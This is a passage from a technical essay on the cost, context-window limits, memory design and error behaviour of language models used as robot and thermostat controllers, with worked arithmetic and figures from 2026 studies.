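General models usually write movements as decimal numbers, so the number of decimal places sets the precision. A gripper target with three coordinates, three angles and a gripper command takes around 30 tokens. Free text also allows answers that no motor can use. Jedlicki and colleagues found two answers, among more than 7,500 from Astra, with a number partly in words, such as "0. seventeen". With a code like RT-2's, software can prevent this by allowing only the 256 valid numbers.

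### The price of one hour

If each request contains only the latest state, the bill is

cost = steps × [input tokens × input price + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price]

Reasoning tokens cost the same as other output tokens. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026), a study of open models as robot controllers, counts them once because the provider's output token count already includes them.

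Suppose a loop runs for an hour at one step a second. Each state takes 160 tokens, enough for a dozen labelled readings or a small picture with a few readings, and each command takes 20. In November 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gave GPT-6.2 Astra's rates per million tokens as $8 for input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. Over 3,600 steps, the 576,000 input tokens cost $4.61 and the 72,000 output tokens cost $2.88, for a total of about $7.50.

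A controller that takes the past into account costs far more, because the provider charges for everything the model reads in each call. The first request contains one state, the second two, and the last 3,600. The total is

160 × (1 + 2 + … + 3,600) = 160 × 3,600 × 3,601 / 2 ≈ 1.04 billion tokens

At the full input price, that costs about $8,300. The bill grows with the square of the number of steps, so a two-hour run would cost about four times as much as a one-hour run.

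Caching makes this much cheaper. As the model reads a request, it computes intermediate results for every token, and each result depends on all the tokens before it. The provider can store these results. If the next request begins with exactly the same tokens, the model reuses the stored results and processes only the new tokens. At the cached price, the hour with full history costs about $420. In the robot experiments in *RoboICL* (2026), which gave Astra demonstrations to imitate, 92.4 percent of 122.5 million input tokens came from the cache.

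The $420 leaves out several charges:

- Long requests cost more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page doubles the input and cache rates for any request above 272,000 input tokens and raises the output rate by half. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, lists the same rule for the newer model. The history passes that limit after step 1,700, which raises the bill from $420 to about $750. In *RoboVerify* (2026), about a tenth of one robot agent's requests on the RoboDojo benchmark were over the limit.
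- Reasoning costs extra, and according to TrustList, nobody can switch it off entirely in GPT-6.2 Astra. At 200 reasoning tokens per step, an hour costs another $29, nearly four times the whole bill for a loop that sends only the latest state.
- Every request also needs instructions. *VLCP* (2026), a system in which a model repeatedly rewrites a robot's program, begins each request with about 8,000 tokens of fixed text. Over 3,600 calls, that much text would add about $12 from the cache or $230 at full price.
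- Keeping the model's own commands in the history makes it an eighth longer. The fee for writing new tokens to the cache adds only about a dollar.

The estimate of 3,600 steps per hour also leaves out the model's decision time, which would lower the cost of the loop without improving its performance. GPT-6 Astra needed 3.3 seconds per decision in Realtime-Bench. At that speed, an hour has room for about 1,090 steps, and the cached history would cost about $40.

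### Why a sliding window can cost more than the whole history

Sending only the last ten minutes of readings saves tokens, but the model then has to process all the readings again at full price at every step. This is because the software adds the newest reading and drops the oldest each time, so the request differs from the previous one starting at the first reading after the instructions.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) found this in an agent that operates a computer from screenshots and keeps only the last ten. From the tenth step on, the images changed in every request and the cache no longer helped.

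Cutting the history in blocks avoids most of the problem. The software lets the history grow to twenty minutes, cuts it back to ten in one go, and lets it grow again, so only the first request after each cut loses the cache. The table compares these designs for the same hour, excluding the charges listed above.

| What each request contains | Tokens read | Cost of the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Latest state only | 0.6 million | $7.50 |
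| Whole history, no cache | 1,037 million | $8,300 |
| Whole history, cached | 1,037 million | $420 |
| Last ten minutes, sliding | 317 million | $2,300 |
| Ten to twenty minutes, cut in blocks | 461 million | $200 |

The sliding window uses less than a third as many input tokens as the whole history but costs more than five times as much, so token count alone does not reliably predict cost.

### What robot experiments have cost

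Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot on wheels through 510 episodes. Each request included the episode's history so far, and 91.5 percent of the input came from the cache. An episode still cost $7.82, made up of about $3.44 for cached input, $3.06 for writing to the cache, $0.76 for other input and $0.56 for output. The input, which described the state and included instructions and history, cost about thirteen times as much as the output. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the same tokens would cost about $4.90.

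Controlling a physical robot can cost a similar amount. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests that the data company Toloka ran on a two-armed robot in October. The harder test had 20 fixed scenes, each with three objects and two containers, and the robot had to put a named object into the right container. When Astra chose the movements from the camera images, the robot succeeded 90 percent of the time at about $5 an episode. Toloka also had Astra write a conventional control program in advance. That program recognised objects well but succeeded only 30 percent of the time on the same test, largely because nobody had foreseen cases such as oddly shaped clamps. Nearly all of its token cost comes from writing the program, so the cost per use falls the longer it runs, but only on objects it can handle.

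Longer tasks cost more. In a household robotics competition, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) used Astra for 14 tasks where a trained policy did poorly. Astra raised the average score on those tasks from 0.108 to 0.639, but a typical episode took 38 minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The highest figure comes from *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models. On the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots, the best language model fully completed one task in ten. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in tokens.

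### Counting the failures

Playground's $115 and Toloka's $5 measure different things. Toloka's figure is the cost of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. *CAPEX* (2026), which studies how to turn a general model's behaviour into cheaper robot policies, adds up the cost of all attempts, failures included, and divides by the number of successes:

cost per success = average cost per attempt / success rate

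Cost per success is a better measure than cost per episode because whoever runs the robot needs completed tasks and has to pay for failed attempts too. Open Robot Skill, an agent *RobotUse* (2026) used for comparison, cost $1.38 per episode but $7.13 per success.

| Test | Design | Per attempt | Success rate | Per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedlicki and colleagues, simulated memory tasks | Astra, whole episode in context, about ten calls | $0.39 | 92.1% | $0.42 |
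| Yao and colleagues, simulated mobile robot | Astra alone, growing history | $7.82 | 46.7% | $16.82 |
| Yao and colleagues, same robot | Astra, able to call the VLA π0.5 | $2.63 | 53.0% | $4.99 |
| Toropov, real two-armed robot | Astra choosing movements from images | about $5 | 90% | about $5.60 |
| Playground, hardest real-robot tasks | Best language model | about $11.50 | about 10% | about $115 |

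(The per-success figures for Jedlicki and colleagues and for Toropov, and the per-attempt figure for Playground, come from applying the formula to the published numbers.)

The tasks differ too much to rank the designs from the table, except in the two rows from Yao and colleagues. The table does show that keeping the whole history need not use many tokens. The simulated memory tasks needed only about ten calls per episode, so the history stayed short. But the simulator waited an average of 18 seconds for each answer, and its motion planner moved the arm between the model's targets. A loop that had to correct the arm every second would make many more calls.

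Failures can also cost more than successes. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), failed episodes on short tasks tended to run close to the limit of 40 calls. A model that succeeds more often would then also spend less per attempt. On the other hand, the formula ignores what happens after a failure. If a person has to spend *d* dollars' worth of time resetting the scene, the cost per success becomes

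[cost per attempt + (1 − success rate) × *d*] / success rate

If *d* is $2, Playground's figure rises from $115 to $133, while Toloka's rises by about 20 cents. Neither formula covers the case where the robot breaks the glass and can't repeat the task.

When the camera shows everything the model needs, dropping the history can cut costs sharply while the model succeeds only somewhat less often. *单任务要花36美元成本，OpenAI这机器人路线能走通吗？*, an article by 数码选购课 (2026) on the Chinese site Sina Finance, reports results from an NVIDIA study on RoboLab. An Astra agent that succeeded in 74.8 percent of attempts cost about $36.40 per success. With independent calls that carried no history, Astra succeeded in 66.3 percent at $1.96 a task. Even if the $1.96 is a price per attempt, each success cost about $3, a twelfth of the cost with the full agent.

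These prices add up fastest where decisions are frequent. A factory arm that makes six picks a minute would cost $1,800 an hour at $5 a pick. A supervisor that adjusts a thermostat every half hour makes 48 calls a day, which would cost about 50 cents in total if each call used 160 input tokens, 20 output tokens and 200 reasoning tokens. A VLA running on the robot's own computer has no token bill, but its owner pays for the hardware, the electricity and any further training.

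### Falling prices and rising success rates

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, Toloka's $5 episode would cost 38 cents after one year and 3 cents after two. The factory arm would cost about $140 an hour after one year and about $11 after two.

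This extrapolation assumes that the cost of robot control follows the same trend as other benchmarks, but that trend varies widely between benchmarks. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell about 750-fold in under 18 months, while a steady 13-fold annual fall would give a drop of about 47-fold over 18 months. The cost of robot control could fall faster or slower than the average.

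Some early evidence suggests that cheaper models perform about as well as expensive ones in robotics. Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15 percent of the cost per task, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. On the firm's robotics test, Sol scored 78 and GPT-6.2 Astra, whose tokens cost four times as much, scored 79. The close scores may overstate Sol's ability on difficult tasks, because the test is a preview and the leading models can already do most of its basic tasks.

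An operator has to change models to benefit from such a fall in price. The list price of input and output fell by only 20 percent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although cached input became 60 percent cheaper. At the older prices, the hour with cached history would have cost about $1,050 instead of $420. Most of the saving comes from moving to a smaller model that now performs as well as a larger one. The new model may handle the same scene differently, so the operator also has to pay to test it on the robot.

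Playground projects a lower cost per completed task without assuming cheaper tokens. If the pace of improvement since September holds for another year, the company expects the top system to complete about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, in about three minutes and for about $12 each, "purely by failing less". An attempt costs about $11.50 today, so each completed task would cost just under $13 at a 90% success rate, compared with about $115 at 10%. At the slower pace of the past two years, the top system would complete about a quarter of the tasks, at about $46 each.

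The projection's weak point is its assumed pace of improvement. Raising the success rate from one in ten to nine in ten means raising the odds of success from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase. The recent trend covers less than three months, and two releases eight days apart, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, account for most of the jump. Playground believes that the leading companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots. Such training could produce steady gains, or its first round could already have brought the easiest ones. The projection also assumes a constant cost per attempt, which may be too pessimistic if successful attempts end sooner, or too optimistic if the remaining tasks need longer reasoning or more checking.

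The cost will probably take more than a year to fall to about $1 per completed task, the figure that multiplying the two trends would give and roughly what a worker on $20 an hour earns in three minutes. The trends overlap, because Epoch AI measures how quickly a fixed level of performance becomes cheaper, while Playground projects how quickly the best performance improves. The first system to complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks will probably be a new and expensive model, and the large price cuts come later, when smaller models catch up.

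## Context length and the memory of past events

Falling prices make it cheaper to send a model a long history, but they don't change the limit on its length. A general model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so any past information it needs has to fit in the context window every time.

### Why the window has a limit

A language model relates tokens to one another through a calculation called attention. For every token it computes three lists of numbers, the query *q*, the key *k* and the value *v*. It then compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* up to that point, and the result sets how much of token *j*'s value goes into the model's representation of token *i*:

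weight(i, j) = e^(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ e^(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here *d* is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over all tokens up to *i*, so the weights add up to 1. A text of *n* tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons in each layer of the model, which is half a million for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million.

Memory is the other constraint, because caching stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token. In a model with 80 layers that each store 2,048 two-byte numbers per token, every token takes up about 330 kilobytes. A million tokens take up about 330 gigabytes, slightly more than four H100 cards can hold. The hardware also has to read these numbers to generate each new token, so a long history slows the answer.

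A different design can raise the limit on how much text a model can use. *MSA* (2026) describes a model that can work with 100 million tokens because it attends only to selected parts of its stored text. Its question-answering score fell by only 8.8 percent between 16,000 and 100 million tokens, while the score of the ordinary model of the same family had already collapsed at 512,000. This design suits answering questions from a huge library, because most of the library is irrelevant to any one question.

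### Current windows and how quickly they fill

The leading general models all have context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, of which the input can take up at most 922,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 1 million, and LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic* lists the same figure for the newer Fable 5.2. According to Google's *Long context*, many Gemini models have windows of 1 million tokens or more, and AI Toolbox (2026) puts the Gemini 4 models at 1,048,576. A model's actual limit can be lower than the documented one. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, a developer reports that this robotics model rejected inputs above 131,072 tokens, an eighth of its documented limit.

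How long a million tokens last depends on the plant and its sensors:

- The loop from the cost example, with 160 tokens of readings a second, fills the window in 6,250 seconds, or about 1 hour 44 minutes.
- Ten camera images a second at 1,000 tokens each fill it in 100 seconds.
- A thermostat that records one labelled reading of 13 tokens a minute takes 53 days.

These times count only the measurements. If the model in the first loop also writes 200 tokens of reasoning and a 20-token command every second, and the software keeps them, the window is full after 44 minutes. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that newer Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default and that this reasoning counts towards the limit. A request can also contain no more than 600 images, so the camera loop would hit that limit after one minute, with 400,000 tokens still unused. When the input is too long,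 the service returns an error, so the control loop receives no command unless the software has shortened the history in time.

### Why text that fits may still go unused

The context window limits how much input a model can use, but models become less reliable well before they reach that limit. Chroma's *Context Rot*, a 2025 test of 18 models, found that reliability fell as inputs grew longer, even on simple tasks. Anthropic also uses the term "context rot" for the loss of accuracy and recall in its own models.

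One possible reason is that, under the attention formula, irrelevant text can dilute relevant text. Suppose one old reading matters and its comparison score is 10 points higher than every other token's. It receives 96 percent of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 2 percent among a million. This is only an illustration, because real models make many such comparisons in parallel and can learn sharper scores.

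*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how the performance of 26 models declines with longer inputs on tasks such as finding facts, reasoning and answering questions about code. It tested most abilities at eight lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens and computed an overall score for each model, first for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and then for the full range. Including the longer inputs lowered the score by 24.3 percent on average. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by only 8.5 percent, while that of one version of GLM-4.7 fell by 60.5 percent. If an input exceeded a model's window, the test software cut out the middle of the input, so some of the largest losses may come from a small window.

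The loss also depends on the task. GPT-5.2's score for finding facts fell from 88 to 47, but it still scored 98 at learning from examples in the prompt. Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises retrieval above 99 percent for Gemini, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's score in ATLAS fell from 85 to 50. ATLAS required models to resolve a chain of eight related items, which is much harder than finding a single fact.

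Long inputs also make invented answers more common. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents. The median loss of accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens was 10.4 percentage points. GLM 4.5 Air made up answers about things not in the documents 3.4 percent of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12.4 percent at 128,000. A controller with this fault might invent a valve reading and act on it.

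A model restricted to a fixed list of answers can also lose accuracy on long inputs. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, which picks from a list of actions, and found that its accuracy fell from 93.5 percent on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5 percent at around 20,000. The longer questions may have been harder in other ways, but accuracy also fell on two tests that varied only the length. Jev and the two language models in the study were worst at using evidence from the middle of the input. A loop that adds 160 tokens of readings a second reaches 20,000 tokens in about two minutes.

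A controller usually needs to know the current state after many changes, which is harder than looking up a fact. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested this ability, which they call state tracking, in *LEAPS*. One task has 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. The model reads a list of cup swaps and has to work out where the balls on one table ended up. A person can do this with pen and paper by updating the positions after each swap, and the list of positions never gets longer.

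At 512,000 tokens, leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often did no better than a naive guess on this task and two similar ones, although they recalled facts almost perfectly. Some of the smaller open models worked through the swaps one at a time until they ran out of reasoning tokens. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens helped little.

Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, because they wanted to test what the models could do by themselves. A real control system could use code, and a few lines would track the cups without error. The test also predates the newest models, which may do better. But it shows that giving a model the full record of events is a poor substitute for keeping a running account.

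### The state of a plant

Control engineers have an exact term for such an account. The state of a plant is a set of quantities that contains everything about the past that matters for the future. If *x* is the state, *u* the command and *w* any outside disturbance, then

x(t + 1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Earlier states do not appear on the right-hand side. Once a controller has *x*(t), the rest of the history cannot improve its prediction.

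The state of the heated room includes the temperature of the radiator as well as that of the air. Suppose the thermometer shows 19.5°C and the boiler is off. If the boiler ran until a minute ago, the radiator is still hot and the room will keep warming, but if it has been off for two hours, the room will cool. A controller without a sensor on the radiator can estimate its temperature from the last hour of boiler commands, so a short history can replace a missing measurement. The running total in a PID controller is a similar summary of the past. It reflects how much extra heat the room has needed, but not when.

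A cook who takes over a half-finished recipe can see how brown the onions are and doesn't need to know how they got that way. But the cook can't see whether someone has added the salt or when the bread went into the oven. A note such as "salted, bread in since 6:10" is enough to continue. An hour of video at ten images a second would contain the same information but take 36 million tokens.

Some facts matter only much later, and it is easy to leave them out of the state:

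- **Hidden wear.** Limescale gradually weakens the boiler. The sign is that warming the room by three degrees now takes 35 minutes instead of last winter's 30, which nobody will notice unless last winter's figure is on record.
- **Slow drift.** A thermometer that reads a tenth of a degree higher every month will be 1.2 degrees off after a year. The thermostat then holds the room at 18.8°C while the log shows a steady 20. A longer temperature log would not reveal the fault, but one comparison with a second thermometer would, and from then on the controller needs only the size of the error.
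- **An earlier promise.** If the caretaker has promised a choir 21 degrees until Friday, no sensor will ever show it.

In all these cases the missing information is only a number or a sentence, but it is hard to know in advance that it is worth keeping.

### Keeping the past outside the window

The simplest way to keep a long-running loop within its window is a running summary. Anthropic offers this as an automatic service called compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary when the window is nearly full. The model may leave out a detail that looks unimportant when it writes the summary but turns out to matter later. The loop that fills its window in 1 hour 44 minutes would need about 14 summaries a day. If each had a 95 percent chance of preserving a particular fact, the fact would have a 49 percent chance of surviving the day. Mistakes can also pass from one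 summary into the next without being marked as mistakes.

Written notes avoid this repeated rewriting, because the model records a fact once in a file and the software can include that file in every request. In Artificial Analysis's humanoid robot test, models could keep only notes and code from practice. But notes don't help with facts the model failed to record, and an outdated note can be worse than none, such as one that says "The red cup is empty" after somebody has filled the cup.

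A third option is to store everything in a log outside the model and search it when needed. Nothing is lost, but the model has to use the right search terms, so retrieval works better for single events than for trends. A search for "boiler fault" would miss the boiler's wear, which appears as a small difference between thousands of ordinary readings. A program that calculates the average warming time for each month would find it easily.

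Control engineers usually prefer a state estimator, a separate program that keeps a current estimate of the state and corrects it with each measurement. The best-known kind, the Kalman filter, first predicts the next reading from a model of the plant and then moves its estimate part of the way towards the actual reading:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

If the prediction is 19.8°C, the reading is 20.2°C and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 19.9°C. K is larger when the sensor is more reliable than the prediction. The language model then receives a few current numbers, however long the plant has been running. But the estimator tracks only the quantities its designer included. If the thermometer's drift is not among them, the estimated temperature will include the false warmth. Even if the designer includes the drift, a single thermometer may not provide enough information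 to separate it from the room's true temperature. An estimator also needs equations for the plant, which are easier to write for a boiler than for a kitchen where people keep moving things.

### Experiments with robots that have to remember

VLAs have much less memory of past events than general models, because many use only the current image. *HeLM* (2026) gives the example of a robot that presses a red button, loses track of what it has done and presses it again. *RMBench* (2026) points out that most robot policies use a fixed-length history and cannot select the information they will need later.

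*RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on 16 simulated tasks that require a robot arm to count, find objects it can no longer see, recognise an object it saw earlier or repeat a movement from a video. All the variants used the same VLA, π0.5. In one group, a second model used the current picture and the list of earlier steps to write the next step, in some versions with the position of the object. Another group received up to 512 visual tokens from earlier pictures, the same number that π0.5 uses for its current view. A third group compressed the past into a learned internal memory of fixed size.

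The table shows the success rates, in percent, for all tasks together and for four of them.

| Memory | All 16 tasks | Repeat a pick a set number of times | Find a cube under a cover | Copy a path from a video | Stop a moving cube at the right moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 42.9 | 20.4 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Notes with positions, written by a model | 32.7 | 92.7 | 88.7 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Evenly spaced earlier pictures | 44.5 | 87.3 | 32.7 | 53.6 | 42.0 |
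| Perfect notes from the simulator | 84.1 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 49.7 |

Notes worked well when a few words could express what mattered, such as a count or a place. Pictures were better for the shape and timing of a movement. The best fixed-size learned memory reached only 22.4 percent overall, which Dai and colleagues attribute to unstable training. This memory could in principle have learned to store exactly the state each task needs, so its poor result suggests that learning what to keep is hard.

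The gap between 32.7 and 84.1 percent suggests that most failures with written notes came from what the notes contained. With perfect notes that left out positions, the success rate was only 49.6 percent. However, the simulator's notes also included the next action and its location, so they replaced some of the robot's planning and vision as well as its memory. Notes also could not make up for poor motor skills. Even with perfect notes, the robot succeeded in only 15.6 percent of its attempts to insert a peg.

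A smaller test on a real arm gave similar results. In 40 attempts per setup across four tasks, the robot succeeded 4 times without memory, 19 times with notes and 25 times with earlier pictures. Notes were better for putting a set number of fruits in place (9 of 10 attempts, against 6 with pictures), and pictures were better for drawing a pattern (8 against 2).

These results suggest combining the two, and MemER already does so by keeping selected pictures along with written steps. It reached 42.4 percent in simulation, slightly less than evenly spaced pictures alone, and used nearly five times as much computation as π0.5 without memory. Such a system also needs a way to select the pictures. *MomentMem* (2026), which trains a separate component to do this, notes that selection rules may need changing whenever a task requires a different kind of memory.

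### Size or selection

Context size is a barrier for raw video and will probably remain one. Even a 100-million-token window would hold only 2 hours 47 minutes of video at ten images a second, and an eight-hour shift would produce 288 million tokens. But a controller rarely needs all those images. In RoboMME, 512 well-used tokens, about 1/2,000 of a current general model's context window, more than doubled the success rate. Models given the entire history still failed the cup task, although 300 positions would have been enough to describe every table.

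The main difficulty is therefore choosing what to keep. For a boiler, engineers can choose in advance because they know which quantities affect its behaviour, and a short state description then mostly answers the objection that language models hold too little history. Choosing is harder for a household robot, whose owner may ask in the evening where the keys were that morning. A large context window helps there because it postpones the choice. Short tasks may not require a choice. In Jedlicki and colleagues' memory tasks, which GPT-6 Astra mostly completed, a typical whole episode took up less than 2 percent of the window.

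## Unpredictable outputs and how errors add up

A model with the right history in its context window can still return different commands for the same situation, or the same wrong command every time. Critics call both faults unpredictability, but they have different causes and need different fixes.

### Five sources of unpredictability

The most familiar source is deliberate: the element of chance in how the software picks each token. A setting called temperature controls how large that element is. If the model gives token *i* the score zᵢ, the probability of picking it at temperature *T* is

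p(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the room is cold and, at a sampling temperature of 1, the model gives "on" a probability of 90 percent and "off" 10 percent. With one decision a minute, the boiler is wrongly off for about six minutes an hour. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, the probability of "off" falls to 1.2 percent, or less than a minute an hour. As the sampling temperature approaches zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. Random sampling does more harm when the model writes numbers. If a robot arm should move 0.12 metres and the software draws "72" instead of "12", the command becomes 0.72 metres, six times the correct distance.

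Setting the temperature to zero should make the output repeatable, but usually doesn't. For the 2025 study *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an openly available Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which came up only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

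The same input can produce different outputs because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding discards the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many customers in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Other customers' requests can therefore change a model's scores very slightly, which is enough to reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied. A robot with two equally good ways to grasp a cup might take it from the left or the right depending on how busy the server is.

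Software can prevent this by always adding in the same order, whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 answers were identical. It also makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines needed 42 to 55 seconds for 1,000 short answers, depending on the version, instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a program for running models. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

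Reproducible outputs help a control loop mainly after an accident, when engineers can feed the recorded pictures back into the model and get the same commands again. They help less while the loop is running, mainly because a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. A 20-token command without reasoning may also come out the same every time anyway, since the Feynman answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, although that evidence comes from only one prompt.

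Small changes in wording can also make outputs unpredictable. "Keep the hall at 20 degrees" and "the hall should stay at 20 degrees" mean the same thing, but they are different tokens and can lead to different commands. Writing a reading as "21.50" instead of "21.5" can have the same effect. Measurements of this effect on robots are hard to find. RoboColiseum, a simulated test of robot models, includes reworded instructions in its robustness tasks. 凤凰网's *智象推出具身世界模型HiDream-O1-Embodied，登顶RoboColiseum扰动适应子榜单* (2026) gives the top average score on these tasks as 0.692. The tasks also change the lighting, the background, the camera position and the robot's starting state, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of rewording. A program that writes every prompt for a thermostat can keep the wording fixed, but a household robot has to handle instructions in its owner's own words.

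Language models also state false things with confidence. Suppose a gripper has closed on empty air and the model reports that it is holding a cup. The model's next command, to carry the cup to the sink, follows from that false report. Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess instead of declining to answer, counting only the factual questions they don't answer correctly. At their highest reasoning settings, the rate was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. This doesn't mean that more than half of their answers are false, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second among all models for factual knowledge. The questions also cover general knowledge rather than physical objects such as cups or valves. Still, a tendency to guess is a problem in a controller whose sensor has just failed.

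Finally, the provider may change the model. If the operator's software requests "the latest version", the change takes effect without any action at the plant. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, according to a September headline from Artificial Analysis. A newer model can be better overall but worse at a particular job. GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the firm's general index but lost 3 on its index of coding agents, mainly because it was more likely than its predecessor to leave key facts out of its answers. A supervisor with that weakness might set the heating correctly but fail to report that a valve is sticking.

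### Unpredictable, random and unreliable

Unpredictability is different from error. Suppose a thermostat chooses a new target at random every half hour, from six temperatures between 19°C and 21.5°C in half-degree steps. Nobody can predict the next target, but the room is always comfortable. A thermostat with its wires crossed, which turns the boiler on when the room is too warm and off when it is too cold, is entirely predictable but wrong every time.

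A language model at temperature zero on a deterministic server differs from both. It always gives the same output for the same input, so it isn't random, but nobody can work out its response to a new picture without running it. Its reliability is a separate matter and depends on how often the outcome meets the specification. The first split in the Feynman answers was harmless by this measure, since Queens is part of New York City and both versions were true. A robot can likewise take a cup from either side without harm, as long as both grasps hold.

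A controller can give different answers to the same question and still be safe. The dice thermostat is safe because its designer limited what the die could do. A language model is harder to make safe because nobody has a list of everything it might do. Engineers can estimate how often it goes wrong only by testing it many times, and the estimate holds only for situations like the ones they tested.

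### One error in a thousand

The best-known argument against using such a model for long runs is a calculation. Suppose it chooses correctly in 99.9 percent of steps and takes one step a second. If errors are independent of each other, the chance of getting through *n* steps without one is

P = 0.999ⁿ

The chance of running for an hour, or 3,600 steps, without an error is about 2.7 percent. The average hour contains 3.6 errors. For a 99 percent chance of an hour without error, the model could average only one error in about 358,000 steps.

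The arithmetic is correct, but it shows that the system will probably fail within the hour only if errors are independent and a single error is enough to cause failure. Neither assumption fits control loops well.

Errors tend to cluster in particular tasks and situations. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks with a simulated robot, each with five practice attempts followed by ten scored ones. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. If every attempt had the same 61 percent chance of success, the probability of ten successes out of ten on any given task would be less than 1 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra did this on three tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. In 90 attempts by all the models together, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any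 laundry into the washing machine. Huxiu reports that, on a real arm, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

Clustering greatly changes the result of the calculation. Suppose the model makes no errors in nine hours out of ten, and in the tenth, when the light is poor, it gets one step in a hundred wrong. The average is still one error in a thousand steps, but the chance of an hour without error is now 90 percent instead of 2.7 percent. The bad hour has about 36 errors, ten times the average. An operator who can recognise the bad hours in advance can keep the robot out of them, but one who tested the robot only in good light would have missed these errors.

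### Errors that feedback repairs

The assumption that one error is enough has a more basic flaw, because control loops are designed to correct errors. If the model leaves the boiler off for a minute too long, the room ends up a tenth of a degree too cool, and the next reading shows it.

A robot arm gives a more exact example. Let *d* be the gripper's distance from its intended path along one direction, *w* a new random error in each step, and *k* the share of the distance that the controller corrects each time it gets a new picture:

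d(t + 1) = (1 − k)·d(t) + w(t)

With no feedback, *k* is zero and the errors pile up. If each is typically 1 millimetre, the typical distance after *n* steps is √n millimetres, or 10 millimetres after 100 steps and 60 after an hour of one step a second. If the controller corrects half the distance at every step, the typical distance settles at

1 / √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 1.15 millimetres

and stays there however long the robot runs. The same model, making the same errors, is useless for an hour's work in one case and quite accurate in the other.

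Feedback can correct only errors the controller can detect. If the model misjudges the cup's position by two centimetres in every picture, the loop will guide the gripper accurately to the wrong place. The correction also has to arrive in time, and it will be too late if the machine is already falling over. Some errors can't be corrected at all. A robot can pick up a block it has dropped, but it can't repair a broken glass or put spilled water back in the kettle.

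The number that matters is therefore the rate of errors that cannot be undone. With one error in a thousand steps, the chance of an hour without an irreversible one depends on how many of the errors are of that kind:

| Errors that cannot be undone | Chance of an hour without one |
|---|---|
| All of them | 2.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 70% |
| 1 in 100 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.6% |

These figures again assume independence, so they are only a guide, but they show how much depends on the plant and its surroundings. An operator who replaces the glasses with plastic cups moves the system to a lower row of the table without changing the model. Even 96 percent may not be good enough. Over eight hours it falls to 75 percent, so one working day in four would include an error that nobody can undo.

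The pessimistic calculation fits fairly well for tasks where every stage has to succeed and the robot rarely recovers from a failure. In Anthropic's tests of low-level arm control, newer models became better at reaching, touching and grasping objects, but still completed the full task at most 5.5 percent of the time. Five stages that each succeed 55 percent of the time would produce about the same result.

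### What repeated trials show

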